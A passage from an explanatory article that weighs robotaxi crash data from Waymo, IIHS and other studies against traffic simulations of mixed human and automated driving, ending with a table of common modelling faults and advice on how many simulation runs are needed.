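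These are the company's own figures, but an outside study supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22 percent were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. Comparing all of a robotaxi company's reports with police records therefore makes its cars look several times more dangerous than they are. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that serious in about 50 million miles.

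Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate across four cities was 68 percent below that of human drivers, although it was higher in Austin. The 64 crashes are spread over all four cities, so the figure for a single city can be based on very few crashes.

Human drivers covered roughly 222 billion miles in the same places and years, so only about one mile in 4,400 was driverless. This record doesn't cover traffic in which half the cars are automated, but it does test the start of the curve, where few are. In the pair formula, a human-driven car among human drivers takes part in conflicts at a rate of 2, once as follower and once as leader. A lone automated car takes part at a rate of *h* + *u*. If the formula is applied to injury crashes, Waymo's 82 percent reduction means that *h* + *u* is about 0.36, far below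 2, the value above which conflicts would increase as the first automated cars are added.

With that value, crashes at a share of 50 percent would be 0.34 + 0.25*a* times today's number. Even if two automated cars were as likely to crash with each other as two human drivers are (*a* = 1), crashes would fall by 41 percent. The calculation is rough because some crashes involve only one vehicle or a pedestrian. The record may also omit crashes that an automated car provokes without being hit, for example when the driver behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car.

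The result applies to cautious Level 4 robotaxis on city streets. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways, so it can't confirm or refute the findings of either thesis, since both simulate motorways. It also doesn't cover Level 2 cars. Autoware's simulated crash rate, about 1,000 times the human rate, shows how much automated systems differ.

### Who hits whom

Biever and colleagues (2020), also in Poland's review, read 115 reports of crashes during tests of automated vehicles in California. The companies did not blame the automated vehicle in any of them. Other drivers ran into it from behind while it was braking, turning or waiting for a gap, or hit its side while it kept to its lane. Because the companies write the reports, they are a poor guide to fault, but the point of impact is harder to get wrong. A simulation should be able to reproduce this pattern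 if its simulated drivers can fail to notice a braking car.

Waymo's crash reductions by type provide another test of a simulation. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that, over 56 million miles, the cars had 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. An automated car can often avoid a driver who runs a red light, but it can do little about one who approaches from behind. A modeller can put one automated car into simulated human traffic and compare the reduction for each crash type with the real one. If the simulated car reduces rear-end crashes as much as intersection crashes, the simulated drivers behind it probably notice braking too reliably.

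*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) reports 367 cases of emergency braking that observers recorded while riding in driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, over two weeks. The taxis braked because they were too close to another vehicle, because a pedestrian or cyclist was in the way, or because another vehicle cut in. Most simulated automated vehicles brake smoothly and only when their braking formula requires it. A modeller could add sudden stops in these situations to see how often the simulated human drivers behind fail to react.

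### People change how they drive

Several experiments in Poland's review suggest that people will drive differently when automated vehicles are common, whereas a simulation fitted to today's traffic assumes they will drive the same way. In a driving simulator, Gouy and colleagues (2014) found that people driving next to closely spaced platoons shortened their own headways and spent more time below 1 s. In a field test by Soni and colleagues (2022), drivers left smaller gaps to automated vehicles than to other people. Louw and colleagues (2021) found that after getting used to automated following, people kept shorter headways when they drove themselves.

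The evidence is mixed, however. Fuest and colleagues (2020) found that drivers did not perceive a car differently when it was marked as automated. In the Wuhan survey by He and colleagues, 80 percent of 417 drivers, pedestrians and cyclists said they would feel safer with a human in charge in an emergency. Such distrust could even make people more careful.

The Poland study tried to include human drivers' adaptation to automated vehicles. Human drivers between two Level 3 vehicles aimed for a shorter headway, but this did not measurably change the headways they kept. They were also less willing to open a gap for a Level 3 vehicle, so Level 3 vehicles had to change lanes with less room and slow down to restore their distance.

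Shorter headways could cancel much of the benefit, depending on how long people's lapses last. With Waymo's value for *h* + *u*, *a* = 0.2 and half the cars automated, crashes would be 0.39 times today's number if people kept their present headways. In the earlier example of two error models, shortening the gap from 25 m to 16 m multiplied crashes by 2.7 when lapses were short and by 1.3 when they were long. If those multipliers applied only to human drivers following each other, total crashes would be 0.82 times today's number with short lapses and 0.47 times with long ones.

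Robotaxi records can't show this change in human driving while driverless cars are so rare, because most human drivers hardly ever meet one. And if people did start to follow each other more closely, the human crash rate used as a benchmark would rise, and Waymo would look safer by comparison. Rahmani and colleagues say earlier surveys did not fully address whether simulated drivers stay realistic when the traffic around them changes. Experiments in which people drive among many automated vehicles can supply the missing data before such traffic exists.

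### Faults to look for

| Fault | How to recognise it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers make no errors | The all-human run has no crashes, and the vehicle types differ only in headway, reaction or acceleration | Measures driving style and leaves out most of the expected benefit |
| Errors are too mild to cause a crash | Very short reaction times, or a rule that always makes drivers brake in time | Human drivers look safer than they are |
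| Automated vehicles are perfect | No sensor, software or takeover failures at any share | The benefit at 100 percent is an assumption |
| Too few runs | One random seed, short runs, or no range around the averages | Chance differences look like effects of automation |
| Conflicts reported as crashes | A "crash reduction" based on time-to-collision | Overstates or understates the benefit, depending on how often conflicts end in crashes |
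| Time steps counted as encounters | The count changes with the length of the step | A few long encounters dominate |
| Several things change together | Traffic volume, headways and error rates all vary with the share | Nobody can tell which change had the effect |
| Human drivers never adapt | The same human settings at every share | Results at high shares are less reliable than at low ones |

As the share of automated vehicles grows, crashes may not change in proportion to conflicts. A 50 percent fall in conflicts means a 50 percent fall in crashes only if the remaining conflicts are as likely as before to end in a crash, which is doubtful when the driver in a typical conflict is no longer a person. In Seraj's simulation of a motorway weaving section, where joining and leaving traffic cross, potential conflicts fell by 94 percent when 95 percent of vehicles were automated, but crashes would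 not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

Small modelling errors can also outweigh the effect under study. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 20 percent error in reproducing how vehicles interact distorted the safety result by up to 135 percent. A distortion of that size could make a true halving of conflicts look like an 18 percent increase.

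Running too few simulations is the easiest fault to fix. *Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (2023) varied the share of dangerous human drivers from 20 to 100 percent at four traffic densities. It tested each of the 20 combinations once, for five minutes, and acknowledges that this may produce too few collisions to judge the danger. To distinguish a 20 percent fall in crashes from chance, a modeller needs about 180 crashes in the all-human simulation and the same distance driven at the automated share being compared. At two crashes per million miles, that means simulating 90 million miles for each automated share, spread over many random seeds.
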